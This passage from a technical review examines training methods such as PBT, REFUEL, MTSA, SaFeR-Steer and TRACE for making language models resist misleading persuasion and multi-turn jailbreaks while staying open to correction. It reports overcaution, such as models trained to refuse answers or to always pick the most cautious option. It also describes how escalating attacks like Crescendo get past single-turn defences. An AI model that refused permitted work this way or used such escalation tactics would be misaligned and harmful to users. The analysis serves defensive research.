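On the two small models, resist-only training at least doubled the share of right answers they kept, but cut the corrections they accepted by about two-thirds. PBT produced most of that gain in resistance, or a larger one, with little or no loss of openness to correction. The accept-only results are less informative because that training made only the 70B model more open to correction.

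On the 70B model, resist-only training failed even at teaching resistance, and some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. A common test, which measures how accuracy changes when a user asks "Are you sure?", can miss this failure. The original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the question, while accuracy hardly changed for the resist-only model (43.9% to 43.5%) or the PBT model (73.2% to 73.4%). A developer who measured only the change would rate the two trained models about equally, although the PBT model's accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher.

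PBT produces less resistance than resist-only training on a separate test in which an adversary argues for misinformation over several rounds. The 70B model adopted the misinformation in 60.8% of cases before training, 22.7% after PBT and 15.1% after resist-only training. PBT barely helped Mistral-7B, which adopted the misinformation in 44.0% of cases before training, 41.8% after PBT and 17.1% after resist-only training.

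Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what led the trained Llama-3.1-8B to switch answers. The probabilities the model gave the two competing answers predicted its choice about 96% of the time, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. PBT seems to teach a model to adopt whichever answer it rates as more plausible, which works for trivia because plausible answers are more often true.

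### How the mixture changes the result

The best training depends on how often the people who argue with the model are right. If $g$ is the share of persuasion that the model should accept, $R$ the share of right answers it keeps and $C$ the share of corrections it accepts, its total accuracy is

$$A=(1-g)R+gC$$

With Mistral-7B's results, resist-only training gives $0.9\times64.7+0.1\times22.4=60.5$ when one attempt in ten is good, and $0.2\times64.7+0.8\times22.4=30.9$ when eight in ten are.

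| Training | Accuracy, 10% good persuasion | Accuracy, 80% good persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 57.5 |
| Resist-only | 60.5 | 30.9 |
| PBT | 53.6 | 58.0 |

Resist-only training is clearly the best option in the first mixture and far worse than no training in the second. It beats PBT when less than about 24% of persuasion is good, and it beats no training when less than about 48% is good. A benchmark of only attacks has $g=0$, so it would favour resist-only training of this model however stubborn the model became.

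Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly giving way and to rejecting a correction, which a developer may not want. In the second mixture, wrongly giving way would have to be about 13 times as bad as rejecting a correction for resist-only training to be a better choice than PBT. It may well be worse than that for a weapons question, but this is unlikely for a sample paragraph.

Developers also choose the ratio of persuasion the model should resist to persuasion it should accept, and the two amounts needn't be equal. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in audio models, used three examples of misleading feedback for every example of accurate feedback.

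### DuET-PD

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended PBT's approach to safety questions and to three turns of persuasion. Its test, DuET-PD, has 1,300 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and 946 about safety. After its first answer, the model receives three messages and answers again after each one. The messages support a wrong option if the first answer was right, and the right option if it was wrong. They use one of seven techniques, from bare repetition to appeals to evidence, authority or emotion.

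Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o was the most resistant on knowledge questions. It answered 55.85% correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages. The second figure is accuracy over all the questions by Tan and colleagues' own formula, although they describe it as how often the model retained its correct stance. GPT-4o abandoned 51.08% of its right answers and kept 48.92%, which gives $0.5585\times0.4892=0.2732$. Keeping about half is poor, but much better than the nine-model average of 21%. On safety questions, GPT-4o lost only 12.5% of its right answers but accepted just 26.3% of corrections. The largest drop usually came after the first message, as in the pushback tests described earlier.

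Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs from these conversations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies, which politely refuted misleading messages and thanked the user for correct ones. Each turn gave one pair in which the preferred response was this ideal reply rather than the model's original, and another in which it was the right answer to the question afterwards. The resist-only set had 25,610 pairs. The balanced set, which they call Holistic DPO, added 22,722 in which the model accepts a correction. The table gives results after three turns, in per cent.

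| Training | Knowledge, right answers lost | Knowledge, corrections accepted | Safety, right answers lost | Safety, corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Instruction to be cautious, no training | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Resist-only, 20% of the data | 72.1 | 92.3 | 13.6 | 64.8 |
| Resist-only, all the data | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Balanced, all the data | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

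Balanced training raised accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%, while the model accepted corrections about as often as before. It helped much less on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. After resist-only training on all the data, the model almost never changed its answers to safety questions, whether or not the persuasion was correct.

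Results from the smaller resist-only set complicate the case for balanced training. Training on its 5,404 pairs, none of which show the model accepting a correction, gave slightly better results on both knowledge measures than balanced training on 48,332 pairs. On safety, it produced the same resistance, but the rate of accepting corrections was about six points lower, a difference based on the 50 to 75 questions that each model initially got wrong. Balanced training may therefore owe some of its benefit to training less strongly towards resistance overall. This explanation fits PBT's results less well, because PBT more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's resistance without reducing its openness. A comparison of the two approaches should include several amounts of resist-only data.

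### Judgement or just a different lean

Other researchers have tested whether models learn to tell good persuasion from bad or just become harder to persuade. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. They tried six prompting methods, without any training. Among the five that demanded an immediate answer, methods that made models more resistant also made them less open, in roughly the same proportion. The strongest published method raised the share of right answers that models kept on a general-knowledge test by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

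Asking the model to reason first was the exception, improving resistance by 7.2 points and openness by 9.6, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo argue that an instruction only changes how much the model favours its own answer over other people's, while a derivation gives it a new basis for judging them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar link with users. Models that more readily adopted a user's position also more readily adopted one from a source described as reliable, and prompts against sycophancy tended to reduce both.

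Training can do better than this, but not reliably. Ma and colleagues also compared resist-only, accept-only and joint training, using four models and four datasets, with a clearer difference between good and bad persuasion. Their pressure was a wrong answer followed by "Are you sure?", and their evidence was a real reference note, whereas misleading messages in DuET-PD could cite invented studies. Resist-only training on a fact-checking dataset made Llama-3.1-8B yield 32.9 points less often, but it also made the model correct its mistakes about 50 points less often. Joint training was better, but by their count it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

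Qwen3-8B yielded least before training, at 17%, and resist-only training made it yield more on all four datasets. A developer whose model already yields little should therefore check that the training doesn't make it worse. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models drive both yielding and updating, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

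### When there is no right answer to check

Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual questions, although the safety half of DuET-PD covers harmful requests. None of these training studies examines how a model ranks its values more broadly.

The safety questions are also one-sided, even though the training is called "balanced". The right option is always the safe one, so every correction pushes the model toward more caution and every misleading message pushes it toward less. A model could get a perfect score by always choosing the most cautious option, without weighing any argument. This may partly explain why balanced training worked better on safety than on knowledge. It also means the training has no examples in which an overcautious model should help after hearing a good reason.

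Conflicts between values are harder still, because PBT's scoring needs someone to decide which reply is correct. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, used a benchmark's moral labels to decide this. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when told that the right answer was favoured, and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when told that the wrong one was. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

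Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. But the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about the rate expected from guessing. Yielding equally often to both kinds of pressure could mean that the models judged poorly, or that the labels had little to do with how they judged the cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty: when a model changes its verdict on a moral dilemma, it may be responding reasonably to new information or being swayed by rhetoric.

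### Should a priority yield to argument?

On one view, a model should hold some priorities against any argument, however good it seems, because persuasive arguments are easy to produce. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used GPT-4o to write short arguments for chosen positions on a seven-point scale of moral judgement. A compelling case for a position is therefore weak evidence that the position is right. Suppose that one in 10,000 arguments for helping with a dangerous weapon is sound, and that the model accepts 95% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. An argument that convinces the model then has only about a 0.2% chance of being sound. If the model's mistakes were independent, somebody who tried 20 unsound arguments would have a 64% chance of convincing it at least once.

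The opposing view is that priorities should remain open to argument because the people who write them can't foresee every case. A model that ignores all objections will keep applying a badly written rule, and users who notice the problem can't do anything about it. Sound objections are also common in ordinary use. If a third of the tutor's students who object have a good point, then with the same error rates, about 90% of the arguments that convince the assistant are sound.

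Those numbers support a fixed rule where sound exceptions are rare and mistakes are severe, and openness to persuasion where exceptions are common and mistakes do little harm. Even with a fixed rule, the model still has to decide which requests the rule covers, so a user who can't persuade it to set the rule aside can try to persuade it that the rule doesn't apply. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer may want to fix the rule's scope as well and accept that the model will sometimes refuse a legitimate request.

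The tutor's rule needs less protection. If the student argues that the rule is unfair, the assistant can agree in the preferred reply that the point is reasonable and still decline, since only the school can change the rule. If the student says the exercise is ungraded, the assistant should ask for the school's confirmation and offer to comment on a draft in the meantime. A matching conversation should include that confirmation, and the assistant should then write the paragraph.

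## Rewarding single replies or whole conversations

Once the developer has conversations and preferred replies, they still have to decide how to score the model during training. A per-turn objective scores each reply separately, given its history. A whole-conversation objective scores the model on how the conversation goes or ends. The two objectives can score the same reply differently. If the school allows outlines, a judge that scores turn 4 by itself will give the tutoring assistant's outline a good score. A whole-conversation objective will penalize that outline because it helped the student get a finished essay by turn 8. But it will also penalize the explanation of the monarchy's debts at turn 1, which did no harm.

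Most of the evidence in this section is about harmful requests, though the most careful comparison of objectives is about general helpfulness. None of the studies tests a model's wider ranking of values.

### Training on the last reply or on every reply

The simplest choice is to treat everything before the last reply as fixed text and train only on that reply. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe this as a common way to apply methods such as DPO to conversations, since it fits existing software. For example, it can teach the tutor to decline to join the paragraphs into an essay at turn 8. But it doesn't train the tutor's earlier replies, so the tutor may still supply sentences and paragraphs until the final request.

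Training on every reply uses more of each conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a conversation of $T$ turns becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid H_{t-1},q_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the example reply $r_t$, given the earlier turns and the user's latest message. The tutor then practises helping at turns 1 to 3 as well as holding back at turn 6, which should make it less likely to treat a long history as a reason to refuse. But this also reinforces any concessions, so *SaFeR-Steer*, which uses this loss in its first training stage, filters the conversations. One model wrote the pressure and a stronger one answered it, and the researchers kept a conversation only if every reply reached a safety threshold and the replies were helpful enough on average.

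Reply length can also distort this loss. Suppose the assistant writes seven explanations of 300 words each and then a refusal of 20 words. The refusal makes up less than 1% of the words, so if the loss counts every word equally, the model mostly learns to write explanations. Averaging the loss within each reply, and then across replies, gives the refusal one-eighth of the weight.

Whether training rewards single replies or whole conversations, fixed conversations go out of date as the model changes. The model can then have a low training loss but do badly in conversations it helps create. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. Training on conversations generated with the current model (on-policy conversations) reduces it.

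### Finding the reply that earned the reward

Scoring the finished conversation can train a model to avoid replies that look fine at the time but lead to trouble later. The developer also doesn't have to write a preferred reply for each turn. But the judge has to score the earlier replies as well as the last one. Otherwise, the assistant can write the essay at turn 7, refuse at turn 8 and get full marks. The judge must also score helpfulness, or a model that always refuses will get full marks.

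Even an accurate final score leaves the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which replies earned it. The crudest method makes all the replies in a high-scoring conversation more likely and all those in a low-scoring one less likely. Harmless replies turn up in both kinds of conversation, so the errors tend to cancel, but this takes more data as conversations get longer. Suppose the final score is the average of $T$ turn scores that vary independently, each with standard deviation $s$. Improving one reply by $d$ raises the final score by only $d/T$, while the other turns add random variation of about $s/\sqrt{T}$. The number of conversations needed to detect the improvement is then roughly proportional to

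$$\left(\frac{s/\sqrt{T}}{d/T}\right)^2=\frac{T s^2}{d^2}$$

By this estimate, fifty-turn conversations require ten times as many examples as five-turn ones, and each example is also ten times as long.

REFUEL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, narrows down what caused a conversation's final score by comparing two versions of the conversation. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, where it writes two different replies. Each version then continues independently to the end. Because the versions are identical before that turn, a difference in their scores must come from the two replies or from chance in the later turns.

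The loss follows from a standard trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the current model. Let $h$ be the history with the user's latest message, and let $Q(h,y)$ be the average final score if the model gives reply $y$ and then carries on as usual. The best new model under this trade-off is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid h)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid h)\,e^{\eta Q(h,y)}}{Z(h)}$$

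where $\eta$ controls how far the model may move and $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(h)$ directly, because it sums over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for a second reply $y'$ removes it:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right]=Q(h,y)-Q(h,y')$$

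The two values of $Q$ are also unknown, but the final scores of the two conversations, $R$ and $R'$, equal them on average. REFUEL therefore trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The bracket is the same kind of lead that DPO uses. The difference is that DPO always favours a larger lead, while this loss sets a target for it.

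Suppose that at turn 4 the tutor either asks the student to draft an outline or supplies one. The conversation scores 0.8 if the tutor asks and 0.2 if it supplies the outline. With $\eta=1$, the target is 0.6. Before training the lead is zero, so the loss is 0.36. The loss reaches zero once the odds of asking rather than supplying have risen by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. If the odds rise further, the loss increases again.

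A single pair can still favor the worse reply. Suppose the assistant keeps the rule to the end in 60% of conversations after asking for a draft and in 40% after supplying the outline, and the judge scores 1 for keeping the rule and 0 for breaking it. Asking therefore scores 0.2 higher on average. But in 16% of pairs, the assistant keeps the rule only in the conversation where it supplied the outline, so training pushes the model toward the worse reply. In another 48%, the scores are equal. Estimating the difference to within a standard error of 0.05 would take about 190 pairs at that turn. The method needs many pairs because it has no separate network that predicts the final score, though leaving that network out saves a lot of memory.

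The model must also sometimes give the better reply. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can come close to the performance of any strategy that its training conversations cover, though the possible shortfall grows with the number of turns. Their proof doesn't guarantee that it will discover other strategies. If the tutor writes the paragraphs at turn 7 every time, both versions of the conversation contain the same failure, and the difference in their scores doesn't measure the effect of refusing.

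### MTSA

*MTSA* applies the same loss to harmful requests. It trains two older models, Zephyr and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters, over three rounds. The simulated attacker trains alongside the target model, but each uses its own objective.

In each round, the researchers randomly chose 600 of 2,073 harmful aims and 1,000 of 3,000 harmless prompts. The attacker pursued each harmful aim for up to five turns. The researchers then produced alternatives to the target model's harmful replies. In the first round, the model was still too unsafe to supply good alternatives, so they rewrote its replies using a safety instruction. In later rounds, they sampled several replies from the model.

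Each alternative conversation then continued to its end. A reward model scored the result for safety and helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed a pair. Training used the difference between their final scores to update the model on the reply where the two versions diverged. An early reply can therefore be treated as the worse one because of what it led to at turn 5, even if a judge would have accepted it by itself.

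REFUEL compares two independent continuations, so the difference in their scores is right on average. This procedure instead compares the best and worst of several, whose scores reflect luck in the continuations as well as the quality of the replies, so the gap used in the loss tends to be too large. The comparison can still favour the right reply on average, but the model may change more than it should under REFUEL's derivation.

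The table shows results before training and after three rounds. The first three measures are percentages of harmful outcomes, and higher scores are better on the two measures of general ability.

| Test | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the final simulated attacker | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
| BeaverTails, single harmful prompts | 24.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 10.4 |
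| CoSafe, harmful questions that refer to earlier turns | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| MT-Bench, general conversation | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval, everyday requests | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |

General ability hardly changed, and Zephyr also became more resistant to two attacks from other research groups. ActorBreaker (the paper uses its earlier name, ActorAttack) succeeded on 43.5% of aims before training and 12.5% afterwards. RedQueen's success rate fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. These results are better evidence of general resistance than the first row of the table, because the target model had trained against earlier versions of the attacker used in that row.

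*MTSA* had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack, which makes the success rates lower than they would be under some other rules. A reply that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user wanted gets a 4. A model that learned to leave out the last part of a harmful answer would therefore appear more resistant, even though it still gave most of the answer. The simulated attacker's 200 test aims came from the AdvBench collection, which also supplied 317 of the training aims, and it's unclear from the paper whether the two sets overlap.

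*MTSA* reports conflicting results on wrongful refusal. Its main results show scores on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, falling from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama 2, where lower is better. However, the text reports that wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%. XSTest also consists of single prompts, so it gives little evidence about unwarranted suspicion late in a conversation. The harmless training prompts came from ordinary chats and weren't matched to the attacks.

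It is unclear how much of the gain in safety comes from looking ahead to the final score. The attack success rate against Zephyr fell by 32 percentage points in the first round, which used the rewritten replies, and by 12 and 7 points in the next two. Supervised fine-tuning on those rewrites might have produced much of that first drop. The method also uses more tokens overall than training on last replies alone. Training itself used 34% fewer, but generating the continuations more than offset that reduction. The paper puts the overall increase at 17%, though its own figures, 2,158 against 1,792, imply 20%.

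### Counting the worst turn

Averaging the scores for all the turns can hide a serious failure. Suppose the replies in one conversation score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and five replies in another score 0.7 each. The averages are 0.72 and 0.70, so training on the average would favour the first conversation, even though the model gave way in its last reply.

*SaFeR-Steer* prevents this by mixing the average with the lowest score:

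$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is a turn's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the worst turn. With $\lambda=0.5$, the conversation that ends in failure gets $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.72=0.36$, and the steady one gets 0.70. In this example, the steady one scores higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.03. Each turn's score combines safety, usefulness and faithfulness, so a needless refusal can also be the worst turn, which makes it harder for the model to earn a high reward by refusing from the start.

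The reward combines per-turn and whole-conversation objectives. A judge scores every reply, but training uses only the combined score. For each starting point, the model has five conversations with a simulated attacker that adapts to its replies. The method subtracts the average reward of the five conversations from each conversation's reward and applies the difference to every reply in that conversation.

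Combining the turn scores into one reward therefore doesn't solve the credit problem. If the two example conversations were the whole group, their average would be 0.53, and training would make all five mediocre replies in the second more likely and every reply in the first less likely, including the four that scored 0.9 before the fifth failed. The judge's turn scores show which reply failed, but the combined reward loses that information. A developer could keep it by adding each reply's own score to the training signal for that reply.

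Counting the minimum also weakens the reward for recovering from a mistake. If the tutor gets 0 for writing a paragraph at turn 6 of an eight-turn conversation, refusing properly at turns 7 and 8 can't raise the minimum, so all the reward for stopping comes from the average. With $\lambda=0.5$, scoring 0.9 instead of 0 on both turns adds about 0.11. With $\lambda=1$, it adds nothing, so training wouldn't reward the model for stopping after one serious mistake. Developers who want the model to recover should keep $\lambda$ well below 1, or start some training conversations just after a concession so that the earlier mistake isn't scored.

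The ablation gives moderate support for this reward. It used the smaller of the two models, with 3 billion parameters, and counted a conversation as safe if its replies averaged at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. This test is strict, since a single reply scoring 0 fails a ten-turn conversation. With the full method, 55.5% of conversations passed for safety and 70.2% for helpfulness, compared with 51.1% and 65.9% without the combined reward. But the main text doesn't specify what reward replaced it, so the difference in safety can't be attributed to the minimum alone.

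Removing the supervised first stage lowered the safety figure far more, to 24.5%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good conversations that the model sometimes produces, and the first stage makes those more common. The rewritten replies in *MTSA*'s first round serve the same purpose.

### Giving more weight to inconsistent turns

Instead of giving extra weight to the worst turn, a developer can give it to turns on which the model sometimes holds and sometimes gives way. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, do this by sampling eight responses and measuring how much the safety scores vary at each turn. If $V_t$ is the variance at turn $t$ and $\bar{s}_t$ is the average safety score, the turn's weight is

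$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},\qquad U_t=V_t\,e^{-\bar{s}_t}$$

The reward for a conversation is the weighted sum of its turn scores, $\sum_t\alpha_t(0.1\,r_t^{\mathrm{help}}+r_t^{\mathrm{safe}})$. A turn gets more weight if the safety scores of its sampled replies vary, especially if their average is low. This is sensible because the model can already give a good reply on these turns but doesn't do so reliably.

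Suppose the tutor's developer scores eight samples at each of three turns. All eight keep the rule at turn 2, two keep it at turn 6, and none keep it at turn 8. If keeping the rule scores 1 and breaking it scores 0, turn 6 gets 37% of the weight and the others get 32% each. If keeping the rule scores 10 instead, turn 6 gets 70% and the others get 15% each. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so the scoring scale largely determines how unevenly the turns are weighted. This undercuts the paper's claim that the weights depend on relative scores and make training robust to different evaluators' habits. A developer should put the scores on a fixed scale and check the resulting weights before training.

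The example also shows a gap in the method, because turn 8, where the assistant always fails, gets no more weight than turn 2, where it never fails. Zhu and colleagues say that their formula penalises consistent failure through the $e^{-\bar{s}_t}$ factor, but at turn 8 this factor multiplies a variance of zero. A larger weight wouldn't help much anyway. Training compares the samples with one another, and when all eight fail equally there is no safer reply to reinforce. The developer first has to supply a safer reply, for instance by supervised fine-tuning.

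Zhu and colleagues found something similar in practice. Reinforcement learning alone brought only modest gains, partly because the model kept answering even when it recognised a harmful aim. They got better results by first fine-tuning it on about 500 examples, including refusals that gave reasons. With both stages, the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 48.9% to 28.1% in eight-turn conversations. Training on SPA-VL, an existing dataset of single exchanges, reduced it to 30.9%, but judges found the resulting model less helpful than the original.

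These figures don't show that the turn weights help. The ablation in the main text removes entire training stages and never compares the turn weights with equal weights. The simplest comparison would set every $\alpha_t$ to $1/T$ and keep the conversations, the judge and the number of samples the same.

*SaFeR-Steer* and Zhu and colleagues both trained models that take images as well as text. Their reward formulas use only turn scores, so a developer can apply them unchanged to a text-only tutor. The size of the gains is less likely to carry over, because adding images can weaken the safety training of the underlying language model and some of the attacks relied on pictures. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that one of their models improved more than the other partly because it was less safe at the start. A modern text model with better safety training may therefore improve less.

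### Comparisons of the objectives

Gao and colleagues give the most direct comparison among these studies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general conversations, with a larger Llama model as the simulated user. Two versions used conversation histories from an existing dataset, and two used histories produced by the current model. In each pair, one version trained only the last reply and the other trained replies at any turn, using the score of the finished conversation. All four used the same kind of regression loss. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's, averaged over five turns.

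| Source of histories | Last reply only | Replies at any turn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Current model | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Each change added about 2.5 points, and both together added about 5. The benefit was clearest late in the conversation. The model trained on last replies with old histories won 60.0% of comparisons at turn 1 but only 48.4% at turn 5, while REFUEL, in the bottom right of the table, rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. This pattern is consistent with mismatched histories doing more harm as the conversation gets longer.

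The differences are small for a test on 500 conversations, where a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points at each turn. Averaging over turns reduces the error, but less than if the turns were independent. Gao and colleagues also ran the three simpler conditions with two other training algorithms. With DPO, using the model's own histories helped more than training at any turn (53.7% against 52.7%), but with the other algorithm it did worse (48.0% against 50.2%). So their conclusion that training on old histories does worse even when every turn gets training doesn't hold for all three algorithms.

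Scoring whole conversations on old histories can also work badly. In a second experiment, the user's messages were fixed in advance. On one dataset, training replies at any turn with old histories won only 34.4% of comparisons, while training just the last reply on old histories won 70.4% and REFUEL won 79.6%. On another dataset, the three methods won 78.6%, 79.6% and 82.8%. A developer who scores whole conversations without generating new histories may therefore do worse than one who trains only the last reply.

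REFUEL differs from last-reply training in two ways: it trains at more turns, and it judges each reply by how the conversation ends. Its advantage could come from either difference, and the experiments don't include a model trained at every turn on a score for that turn alone. If such a model did as well as REFUEL, the benefit would come from training at more turns, and developers could skip playing every conversation out. The experiments also measure helpfulness with a cooperative simulated user. A user who is applying pressure can cite a concession at one turn as an argument at the next, so looking ahead might matter more there than in ordinary conversation.

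The safety studies don't fill this gap. *MTSA* compares its method with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a variant of DPO, and a chart shows better results for safety and helpfulness together after three rounds. But the paper doesn't say whether the other methods were trained on the same conversations, or whether they also got new ones after each round. In *SaFeR-Steer*, 41.6% of conversations passed for safety after supervised training on every reply, and 55.5% passed after reinforcement learning was added. The reinforcement learning stage also added 2,000 conversations and an adaptive attacker, so the change in objective is only one possible cause of the improvement.

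A fair test for pressured conversations would train three versions of one model with the same simulated users, judge and computing budget. One version would score each reply by itself, another would use paired continuations, and the third would add the two signals together. All three would train at every turn and generate new conversation histories between rounds. The test would need unfamiliar attacks, and also matched harmless conversations, because a whole-conversation score could teach the model to shut down any exchange that might later become difficult.

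The tutor's developer can make a reasonable choice without waiting for that result. A judge with the conversation history can detect at turn 6 that the assistant has written part of a graded essay, so a per-turn score takes less computation and penalizes the right reply. The outline at turn 4 is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the student does next. The developer could use the extra computation there to simulate conversations with and without the outline, including some where the student uses it to write the essay themselves.

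## Training on single-turn data alone

To train a model on gradual pressure, developers have to generate multi-turn conversations, score them and replace them as the model changes. They could skip most of this work if training on single harmful requests also taught the model to resist gradual pressure. It might, because many different conversations lead to much the same harmful reply, so a model that has learned not to write that reply after one message may also not write it after eight turns. Almost all the evidence in this section is about harmful requests, with a little about agreeing with wrong answers and none about how a model ranks its values more broadly.

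### Does the history matter if the reply is the same?

Some results favour the argument. Wei and colleagues found that attackers could drop about half of their messages without losing progress. They also retrained TurnGate, the monitor that blocks risky drafts, training each decision only on the reward for that turn. After they recalibrated its threshold, it did almost as well as when it learned from the rest of the conversation. But TurnGate still read the whole history before each decision, so this result supports training with single-turn rewards rather than on single-turn examples.

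The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025). It tested circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful replies by changing the model's internal activations. The defence's developers had trained it on single exchanges, and unseen single-turn attacks succeeded against it 3.8% of the time on average. Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts. Crescendo could use up to ten turns and backtrack ten times, so extra tries may explain part of the gap.

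Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined the model's activations on the final harmful reply from each of five successful attacks. They kept the reply's wording fixed and varied how many earlier turns the model saw. A classifier that was over 99% accurate on single exchanges used the activations to label each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply as harmful or benign. Adding one earlier turn usually cut the share of tokens labelled harmful sharply, and adding more tended to cut it further. The model can therefore represent identical replies differently after different histories, which weakens the main premise of the argument. The evidence is limited because it comes from only five attacks and a classifier trained only on single exchanges.

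Dividing the history into turns mattered much less. The results were nearly identical when the researchers put the whole history into one user message. Single-turn training data may therefore fall short more because it lacks the content of a long history than because it lacks back-and-forth.

*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations exposed more failures than adversarial single prompts with the same aims. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that models that resisted isolated prompts could fail once they had a conversation history. Both papers tested existing models, so a better way of training on single prompts might still close the gap between single prompts and conversations.

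### How TRACE works

*TRACE* (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), published in October 2026, attempts to do this. It is a different method from the *TRACE* that labels an action for every turn. It uses the 400 single-turn pairs mentioned earlier, each with a refusal and a bad reply to the same harmful request. Only 222 of the refusals are distinct, and 21 of the bad replies are empty. The new part of the method is how training treats individual tokens.

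It first decides how much each token of the refusal should count. For this it compares the original model with a public copy whose makers removed the internal direction associated with refusing. If $y_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $c_j$ is the request plus the reply so far, the evidence of refusal at that token is

$$r_j=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid c_j)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}(y_j\mid c_j)$$

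where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the copy. The method then passes credit for later evidence back to earlier tokens:

$$G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ and $G=0$ after the last token. Suppose a refusal consists of "I", "cannot" and "help", with evidence of 1.2, 2 and 0. Then "cannot" gets a score of 2, while "I" gets $1.2+0.5\times2=2.2$. The closest earlier method, W-DOOR, from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), weights each token by its own evidence and would favour "cannot". The new method converts the scores into weights and fine-tunes the model on the weighted refusal. The "trajectory" in its name is the sequence of tokens within this one reply, and no credit passes between turns of a conversation.

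Training also suppresses the bad reply, but only at up to ten positions, where the token's probability has risen most, or fallen least, compared with the original model. These positions can include harmless words because they are chosen only by change in probability. At each one, the method mixes the bad reply's token equally with the model's own ten most likely tokens and trains the model away from the mixture, because a model trained away from only the original word could switch to a similar one.

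The paper's gradient formula implies that this can backfire. Suppose the set contains only the bad reply's token, with a probability of 0.3, and an equally harmful alternative, with a probability of 0.6. The mixture then gives them shares of 0.67 and 0.33. A step on this loss lowers a token's score if its share of the mixture is above its current probability, and raises it if the share is below. The alternative's share of 0.33 is below its probability of 0.6, so its score rises and it becomes more likely. The step raises the alternatives' scores whenever the set holds more than half of the model's probability, although an alternative becomes more likely only if its score rises enough relative to other tokens' scores. Suppression still helped overall in the experiments, since removing it raised the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 27.1% to 34.9%.

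Developers usually mix in harmless examples to protect a model's other abilities. This method instead adds a penalty on the length of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRACE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}\rVert_2$$

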